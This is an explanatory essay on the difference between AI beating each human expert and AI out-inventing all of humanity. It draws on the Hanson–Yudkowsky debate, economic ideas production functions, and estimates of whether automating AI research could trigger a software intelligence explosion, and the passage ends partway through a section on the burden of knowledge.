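# Superhuman at Every Task Versus Out-Inventing All of Humanity: What Would Limit a Population of AI Researchers

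## Two thresholds: beating each human and out-inventing all of them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) use two different standards for calling a system superhuman. A system meets the first, per-task superhuman performance, when it does each of a set of tasks better than any individual human. The second concerns aggregate inventive capacity, the rate at which a whole population, with its tools and institutions, produces new and usable knowledge. AI meets this standard when it produces such knowledge faster than all of humanity working together. Predictions of very rapid technological change often start from evidence about the first standard, but they depend on AI meeting the second.

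Suppose a system beats every living chemist at every task an examiner can set, such as planning a synthesis, reading a spectrum or reviewing a manuscript. Over the next ten years, the world's chemists together will make compounds that nobody has yet asked for, build new instruments, abandon lines of work that fail, train their successors, and sell results to drug firms and battery makers who come back with new problems. We still wouldn't know from the examiner's tests how much chemistry the system would produce if it had the field to itself for a decade.

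The two thresholds differ partly because the second depends on how many copies of a system are running. One copy that works five times as fast as the best chemist can replace a handful of chemists. A very large number of copies could replace the whole profession if the work can be divided among them and laboratories can keep up, but comparing the system with individual chemists doesn't show whether either condition holds. Out-inventing humanity doesn't require beating each human, either. An enormous population of AI systems, each only as good as an ordinary professional, might out-invent humanity while a few gifted people still beat any one of them at particular tasks. AI could therefore cross the two thresholds in either order.

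### One person or eight billion

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposed a scale that includes both thresholds. It uses time to measure degrees of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people across most cognitive tasks. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A 1-second AGI can recognise objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI can handle problem sets, short articles and legal opinions. A 1-month AGI can found a startup or make novel scientific discoveries, and a 1-year AGI beats humans at "basically everything".

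The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo also set aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, reasoning that the hard part is usually being able to do a task at all. That simplification is reasonable for a single task but a poor fit for a whole science, where progress depends heavily on the number of copies.

Ngo added a second variable to describe superhuman systems. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together on tasks for time t, and by "superintelligence" he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The gap between that system and one that beats each person individually depends on how much groups gain from size. If H(n,t) is the most that n people can achieve together in time t, then the ratio H(n,t)/H(1,t) is the factor by which a group outdoes its best possible single member, and so the extra margin a system needs to beat the group. The ratio is close to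 1 for recalling one fact, because the group does about as well as whoever knows the answer, and close to n for preparing tax returns. Invention lies somewhere between, and nobody has a good general estimate of where.

Other definitions fix n at one. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into levels by performance and generality. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, at Level 5, outperforms 100% of humans, and a general system at that level counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI). Measuring percentiles among people who have the relevant skill sets a high bar, but it still compares the system with individuals, task by task. *Position* also leaves physical tasks out of its requirements and counts what a system could do, even if nobody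 has deployed it. Both choices suit a definition of capability, but a working laboratory depends on physical work and on systems that are actually in use.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that paper, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, compares AI with groups of people rather than individuals. It defines ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its concrete standard is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. The system should also finish perhaps ten or more times faster. The 2010 cut-off is there because better tools make people more capable. Without it, the human side could in principle win any contest by first building an ASI and then handing it the problem.

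This is a far higher bar than Level 5, though lower than Ngo's. Tens of thousands of people working for ten years make some hundreds of thousands of person-years, compared with eight billion in Ngo's single year (most of them not worked by scientists). This bar also covers only a "single problem", while humanity works on many at once. A system could outdo an entire field on whichever problem it took up and still fall behind all fields combined if it lacked the computers to work on everything at the same time.

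The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry compares the speed and quality forms with a typical human mind, while its *collective superintelligence* entry requires the collective form to outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many general domains. Companies and scientific fields are cognitive systems of a kind, so only the collective form's definition includes the second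 threshold, out-inventing all of humanity.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI, or one small team, could improve itself so fast that it pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

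Hanson's best argument was a historical case. He imagined a firm called UberTool that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. In his view, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the making of better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was skilled, had the right idea decades early and worked on it for years, yet the tools did not make them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much. Useful tools, he wrote, need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

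Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's software helped his staff but did not change their brains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues more generally that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science and computers to make their brains larger or faster, but that an AI could do the equivalent.

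He also argued that humanity makes poor use of its minds, which bears more directly on the gap between the thresholds. People communicate by speech and spend many years in school before they can start on a problem, and most of them are not scientists. John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, so seven billion brains could in principle amount to seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact. Civilization performs well below that. On this view, a system may be able to match humanity's inventions with far less raw computing power than all human brains combined.

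Yudkowsky believed that science scales very badly with the number of scientists. He conceded that AI systems spreading onto new hardware would not scale much better than human scientists if the reason is that problems get harder as fields grow, or that each discovery has to wait for the one before it. But if the cause is bureaucracy, status and the stubbornness of ageing researchers, a population of AI systems could escape much of it. He favoured this second kind of explanation, though he remarked that the sociology of science was not really his field. Hanson habitually challenges such claims by asking, for every obstacle that holds humans back, why a similar one would not hold back AI, a test Yudkowsky called wise.

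Hanson was arguing against a small team or a single mind, and a developer that can run a very large number of copies of an AI no longer looks like either. That weakens his argument about too few builders. His argument about users holds up better, because many of those small insights come from people who try a tool in circumstances its makers never thought of.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky's example of quality beating numbers was a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the leading player of the time, played over the internet against a World Team in which more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, a fifth master advised it, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky judged that the team had played far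 above the level of its strongest members. It still lost, although its voters together had about ten thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov. He argued that the team lost because people cannot copy skill. No member could work out one aspect of a position and then pass the whole resulting state of mind to a hundred others.

The example is weaker than it looks. Kasparov read the World Team's discussion forum during the game, and when Yudkowsky learned this, he added a note saying that it substantially reduced the weight of the evidence. The game was also close. Later computer analysis found that the position after the fiftieth move was a draw with best play. The World lost the draw four moves later by voting for a pawn advance, although one of its advisers had recommended a queen move that would have kept it.

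Later games have had mixed results. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, could only draw against more than 143,000 people advised by five coaches, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and that move lost the vote by only 700 votes. The year before, Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of around 70,000, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

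Chess is an odd stand-in for invention. A chess team has to agree on one move at a time, and a single bad move can lose the game. Researchers can try a thousand ideas in parallel and keep only the best ten. Adding people should therefore help research more than it helps a chess team, though chess results can't establish how much more.

### What a task score leaves out

A civilization can do many things that no single member knows how to do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Even a pencil is the product of many processes that each take a long time to learn. A test that compares a system with one doctor at a time cannot measure the benefit of this division of labour.

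A population of researchers also benefits from having varied minds. When many people estimate a quantity, their random errors tend to cancel, and members of a group catch one another's mistakes. In a 1932 study by Shaw, one of the experiments that AI Impacts collected, groups of four did much better than individuals on reasoning problems. Nobody solved the hardest two problems, but most of the suggestions that the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Larger groups don't always do better, however. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at a game of twenty questions, and Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. These studies used small groups and short puzzles, so they are weak evidence about a scientific field. Still, the crossword result is a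 reason not to assume that whatever helps people find answers also helps them create.

A civilization also has accumulated know-how, some of it written in manuals and some held only in the habits of the people who do the work. It has telescopes, reactors and factories that took decades to build. Its people also choose which problems to work on, guided by a mix of funding, curiosity and commercial pressure, whereas in a test the examiner has already made that choice.

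AI systems have resources of their own that human populations lack. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with more or faster computers:

- Systems can take in and put out information at very high speed. Current ones read several books in seconds.
- More computing power speeds up their internal processing, either by running steps faster or by running more of them side by side.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's, and they can memorise large parts of the internet.
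- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
- People can copy them without loss, including everything the original has learned, and can pause or restart the copies at will.
- Copies can share experience directly. If they are similar enough they can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to a neural network.

The strongest reply to the list of what civilizations have is that AIs can be copied. A human specialist takes decades to train and then retires. A developer could train one AI specialist and run as many copies as the available computers allow, which removes most of the schooling and much of the difficulty of passing on know-how. Speed also has an advantage over numbers. *Superintelligence 5* points out that ten people looking for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person does, whereas one person running ten times as fast finds it in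 a tenth of the time. A fast mind doesn't need to split the job or explain itself to colleagues.

The replies cover some items much better than others. Perfect copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots, so copying adds workers without adding variety. A developer can counter this by training different specialists, and Genewein and colleagues consider both a future of very diverse systems in market-like competition and one of near-identical copies that pool everything. Sharing experience also has a limit, since a system does not always learn how to choose by watching a record of someone else's choices. Copying software also does not provide more physical equipment, such as particle accelerators.

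### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "task". It can mean only work that another person has set, that has a definite end, and that somebody can grade, or it can mean anything people undertake, including running a research field. Two people can therefore agree that AI will soon beat every human at every task and mean very different things.

Both readings came up in the discussion under Ngo's post. One commenter said that the physicist Ed Witten could pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then answer it himself. Scientists choose which areas to explore, and a test with set questions removes that choice. The same commenter had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light, and had developed their own concepts that made later questions about it easy. Ngo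 replied that it would be unfair to quiz an AI on questions the expert had already studied. The proper task was to "spend a month doing novel R&D for lidar", which his scale already predicted would require a 1-month AGI.

Ngo used the broad reading, and his scale depends on it. He held that even projects longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always break down into subtasks that do not need the full context. If so, a system that masters year-long tasks has most of what it needs for a decade-long programme. But someone has to break the project down and notice when the pieces no longer serve its purpose. Under the narrow reading, that work is not part of the test. Many of AI's most impressive results so far are narrow in this sense, even though they were hard. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture that humans had already posed,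 the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups.

Even the broad reading does not by itself make the two thresholds equivalent. A lone chemist asked to advance all of chemistry for ten years, without colleagues, would achieve very little, so a system could beat every individual at that task and still achieve little itself. For a task that large, the comparison that matters is between the system and the whole profession.

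Nobody can run that contest, because tens of thousands of experts would have to give up every tool invented since 2010 and spend a decade on one problem while an AI worked on the same one. So evidence about the second threshold is indirect, and most of it comes from what human researchers have produced as their numbers grew.

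## How research effort turns into progress

Economists describe that record with an equation they call an ideas production function. It relates the speed of progress to the amount of research people do and the technology they already have. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, used this version to estimate how far a huge AI workforce would speed up technology as a whole:

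growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, the output people get from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The constant α (alpha) only sets the scale and cancels out in comparisons of progress before and after a change.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises the speed by only 68%, and multiplying it by a hundred raises the speed about 32-fold. Speed grows more slowly than the number of researchers because people who work at the same time often duplicate one another's results, which economists call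 the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as technology improves. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is 2.4, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, then each time technology doubles, the same researchers can sustain only about a fifth of the previous growth rate. Restoring that rate would take about nine times as many researchers.

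The estimate of β depends on the value of λ. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that β was 3.1 for the period from 1930 to 2015 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The 0.75 is an assumption, since historical data can't easily separate crowding from rising difficulty. It may also be wrong for AI. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent crowding among humans comes from falling average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows, which would put λ nearer to 1. But copies with the same blind spots might duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ.

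When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. For the whole economy it is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. With research effort growing 4% a year, roughly the average of the past century, technology grows 1.25% a year. Every tenfold rise in research effort has come with roughly a doubling of technology.

### The two populations

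UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counts researchers in full-time equivalents, which are the hours people spend on research and development divided by the hours they would normally work (Our World in Data, 2025). A professor who spends half the week teaching and half on research therefore counts as half a researcher.

By this measure, *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) puts the number of researchers worldwide at 7.8 million in 2013. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times gives 8.854 million for 2018, misprinted as "8,854 million". UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* gives growth of 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, and the same pace since then would bring the total to between 11 and 12 million in 2026. Ayan and colleagues point out that the count depends on who qualifies as a researcher, and MacAskill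 and Moorhouse use a round ten million. Research spending has grown a little faster than the number of researchers, at 4.9% a year after inflation from 2015 to 2023, according to *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026).

One AI developer may already own enough computers to run a population of similar size, if its systems were good enough. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) started from OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a token being a piece of text usually shorter than a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treated that as one researcher's working day and divided the daily capacity by it to get 20 million researchers. Allowing for about a tenfold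 error in either direction, they gave a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This calculation assumes that a system with the skills of a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also assumes that the company devotes all the computing power it has for running models to this work, leaving none for customers. And it counts a day's worth of text as a day's worth of expert work, even though a model can write 500,000 tokens and still fail at the task.

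If the estimate is right anyway, and these AI researchers can work in any field, adding 20 million of them to 10 million humans triples S and makes progress about 2.3 times as fast. At the low end of the range, progress speeds up by 15%, and at the high end, almost tenfold. An AI population could therefore do more research than all of humanity and still only double or triple the pace of technological progress.

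The AI workforce wouldn't stay that size for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the output developers get from a given amount of computing power, at a fixed level of ability, grows about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers by 25 every year. Raising the world's research effort a thousandfold would take about ten billion researcher-equivalents, 500 times the central estimate. The workforce would reach that size in about two years if it grew 25-fold a year, and in about four if it grew fivefold.

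### A thousand times the research effort

We can use the equation to calculate the effect of such a jump. Suppose technology is growing at 1.25% a year when research effort rises a thousandfold overnight, then stays at that level for ten years.

1. The immediate speed-up is 1000^0.75, or about 178. The growth rate goes from 1.25% to about 222% a year, compounded continuously.
2. Set today's level of technology at A = 1. The growth rate is now 2.22 × A^(−2.4), so it falls as A rises. In this equation A^2.4 goes up by the same amount every year, 2.4 × 2.22, or about 5.33.
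3. After ten years A^2.4 has reached 1 + 53.3 = 54.3. Taking the 2.4th root gives A = 5.3.
4. At the old pace of 1.25% a year, technology would need about 133 years to rise 5.3-fold.

The AI systems have done as much work as today's researchers would do in 10,000 years, and technology has advanced as far as it would in about 130 years at the old rate. Nearly half of that progress comes in the first year, when technology more than doubles. By the end of the decade, its growth has slowed to about 4% a year, just over three times the old rate.

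Rising difficulty accounts for most of the shortfall. If λ were 1, so that researchers working in parallel didn't reduce each other's productivity, and β stayed at 2.4, the same jump would produce about 190 years of progress. Bloom's other pair of values, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, gives about 154 years.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort first matches human research effort and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total. They assume no further growth in the computing power for training models and no feedback loop in software. They calculate that technology would reach about 50 times its starting level by the end of the decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. (Solving the equation in continuous time from today's research effort gives a smaller rise, about 33-fold, or 280 years.) Their final workforce is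 ten thousand times larger than the one in the example above, but it produces only two or three times as many years of progress.

They also calculated what it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. Research effort would first have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times as fast, then grow 40% a year to maintain that pace. The total increase over the decade would be about 600-fold.

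These results depend heavily on the shape of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of S, as it might if researchers ran out of useful work to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then speeds up progress about 13 times, compared with about 178,000 times in the original equation before rising difficulty slows it. The thousandfold jump speeds up progress about six times instead of 178. They acknowledge that this version no longer clearly supports a century of progress in a decade, especially once rising difficulty is added back. Historical data can't show which version is right at this scale, because the effective number of researchers grew only about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020.

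### When better AI means more researchers

In all of these examples, the research does not itself produce the extra researchers. AI research differs from most fields because its product can do research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which can then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from this loop alone, without additional computers.

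Most technologies help a little with their own further development. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which surely helped Xerox's staff develop the next one, though this feedback faded almost at once.

Chan and colleagues use A for the quality of AI software and assume that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to it. Replacing S with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With r at 2, doubling research effort eventually makes the software four times as good, which quadruples the effective number of researchers. With r at 0.5, the same doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as good, which is too little to double research effort again, so progress slows.

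The whole economy's r of 0.31 is far too low, but AI software may be different. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI. They measured research input by the number of published papers, and output by the rate at which better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, presents their results for language models and computer vision alongside an earlier estimate for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues.

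| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.31 | – |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |

Chan and colleagues used the averages for the three AI subfields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast AI would progress after full automation. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after a year and a half AI progress would be ten times as fast as today.

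But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts. If r stays the same but λ returns to 0.75, the year and a half becomes about two and a half years.

### How good the estimates are

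Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort because it can miss important work from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. The output data are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for each subfield and so had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

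They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while software efficiency in the field grew at about 1.1. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, just under the threshold. This measure ignores ideas that OpenAI took from universities, where research inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

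Other problems bias the estimates in opposite directions. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only in very large training runs. An estimate of r that credits all of those gains to software will be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

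The need for experiments could change the answer. Ho and Whitfill considered a simple case in which research needs both thinking and experimental computing power, but only the thinking grows. Since they put the share of computing power at about two thirds, r falls to a third of its earlier value, and all their estimates drop below 1.

For these reasons they argue that further statistical analysis of the same data won't help much, and that researchers should run experiments. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen computing budgets and count the improvements each team finds. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much supposed software progress comes from better training data. Some of these tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, so very few organisations could do them.

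Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the Elasticity Institute that first came out in July 2026, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Whitfill is one of its nine authors. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the loop accelerates if the product is above 1:

- The first is the return to research, which is the same as r. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
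- The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They had almost no direct evidence on this.
- The third is how much better software adds to capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they put it at about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). To see how close AI companies are, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points over the same period, so the increase was about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the effect on research as a whole is smaller than the effect on engineers' tasks. By this calculation the loop does not yet sustain itself,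 although they think it is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on setting r at 1. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and Anthropic would be slightly above it, based on the same survey. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper lists figures that AI companies could publish to narrow the uncertainty, including how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

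### More copies and better copies

All the estimates of r so far treat research effort as one quantity, so they assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

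Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. Research needs many different tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. The AI workforce never grows if only capability improves, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

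Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing efficiency's growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. If research work is spread over long and short tasks as METR's test tasks are, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return on capability is then 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

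Both central estimates are above 1, though the estimate for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the range of published evidence, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges and on the model itself, so it isn't a 49% probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer. Its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

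The capability estimate is probably less certain than its high value suggests. It comes from 96 predefined software and research tasks, and it assumes that a task's difficulty is proportional to how long it takes a person. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training, and a shortage for either could stop an explosion even if the model's two conditions are met.

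### Why other fields may not keep up

A software intelligence explosion would give other fields more and better researchers, but it wouldn't give them the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, because a better battery can't do battery research. In a field with the economy-wide values of λ and β, a thousandfold gain in AI labour produces the 130 years of progress worked out above, even if AI software improves far more in the same decade.

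AI might also get better at AI research without getting equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, needs only the narrow ones. They expect progress to accelerate first in work that computers can check quickly, such as software, games and mathematics. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about training data. An AI system can test a change to a program and learn from the result immediately, whereas biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

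Even within AI, one part of the work can improve faster than the rest. Suppose training a model has two steps whose costs add up, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Once that step costs almost nothing, reducing its cost further hardly changes the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, chip-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI starts to help with the other parts too.

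MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would hold some fields back, but they don't think this rules out a century of progress in a decade. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for no progress in particle physics or medicine. This argument works if the fields' contributions add up, but less well where a product needs several fields at once, as a new drug needs both a molecule designed on a computer and a trial in patients. Total factor productivity also gives the most weight to industries where people spend the most money, so a great advance in pure mathematics would barely affect it until somebody put the result to use.

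Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research sectors that help one another and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In their model, a sector whose own returns are too low to accelerate can still do so with help from the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic feedback loops to be slower than the one in software, because the extra output has to pay for new chips and data before it can speed up research again.

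## Why research productivity has fallen

The β of 3.1 in the last section comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure how far progress per researcher has fallen. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people working to improve it. If 100 researchers once kept a technology growing at 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

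"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, because a simple headcount would treat a star and a novice alike. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, roughly how many such people the money could have hired. For the US economy as a whole, that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year. Growth in total factor productivity fell by a little under half over the same period, which means that research productivity fell about 41-fold. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 or 14 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth steady.

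National figures can mislead, though. If an economy now makes more kinds of products, the number of researchers working on each may not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for individual products with long records of both progress and research spending.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. That pace held fairly steady from 1971 to 2014. To estimate the number of researchers behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of the main chipmakers, such as Intel, and their equipment suppliers, then divided by the wage of skilled workers. The industry's research effort rose 18-fold over that period. Since chips kept improving at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year.

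The technology doubled about 21 times in 43 years. If the difficulty rose evenly, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology, which here is 7/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy β is 3.1, so each doubling of technology makes the same percentage growth eight to nine times harder to sustain.

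Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but research productivity fell quickly there because chips improved so quickly. Relative to that improvement, it fell more slowly than in almost any other case in the study. Part of the difference comes from the units, since doubling the transistors on a chip is worth far less than doubling what a whole economy can make from the same labour and equipment. Units also matter for the estimates of r for AI software, which measure progress by savings in computing power. Those estimates can be high even if the software's usefulness grows more slowly.

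### Crops, medicine and firms

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research to improve corn and soybean seed grew about 23-fold from 1969 to 2009. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved each year and found that research productivity fell about fivefold after 1970, even with a partial recovery that began around 2007.

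"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found that each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved through better survival per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. The figure had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier for a while, perhaps when a new method opens it up, before it gets harder. Research productivity also fell by about 10% a year among publicly traded companies, even though they could have shifted research from exhausted products to new ones.

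All of these results measure progress in percentages. Corn yields that rise by two bushels an acre every year grow by a smaller percentage each year, even if breeders are as good as ever. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity in general grows by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If he is right, the 41-fold figure overstates the decline, but most of the decline remains. When 23 times as many researchers produce the same absolute gain each year, each produces a twenty-third as much.

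### Harder problems

The obvious explanation is that people solve the easy problems first. But past discoveries also give later researchers tools and theories to build on, so a growing stock of knowledge could raise or lower research productivity. The ideas production function allows for either case. If we ignore crowding (λ = 1), new ideas per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β).

Past discoveries help each researcher find more new ideas when β is below 1, as it is for chips. But if β is above 0, they don't help enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. When β is above 1, as it is for the whole economy in Bloom's estimate, each researcher finds fewer new ideas as the stock of discoveries grows, which economists call "fishing out".

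Bloom and colleagues inferred how hard the remaining problems are by comparing growth with research effort; nobody has measured this directly. β therefore also reflects anything else that made the average researcher less productive or a new idea less valuable. This matters for AI because a population of AI researchers would face the same problems as human researchers, but not all of the same handicaps.

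### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones described one such handicap in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer or master a narrower field, but narrow specialists need colleagues who know the rest.

Jones tested this on US patents from the last quarter of the 20th century. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which he took as a sign of specialization.

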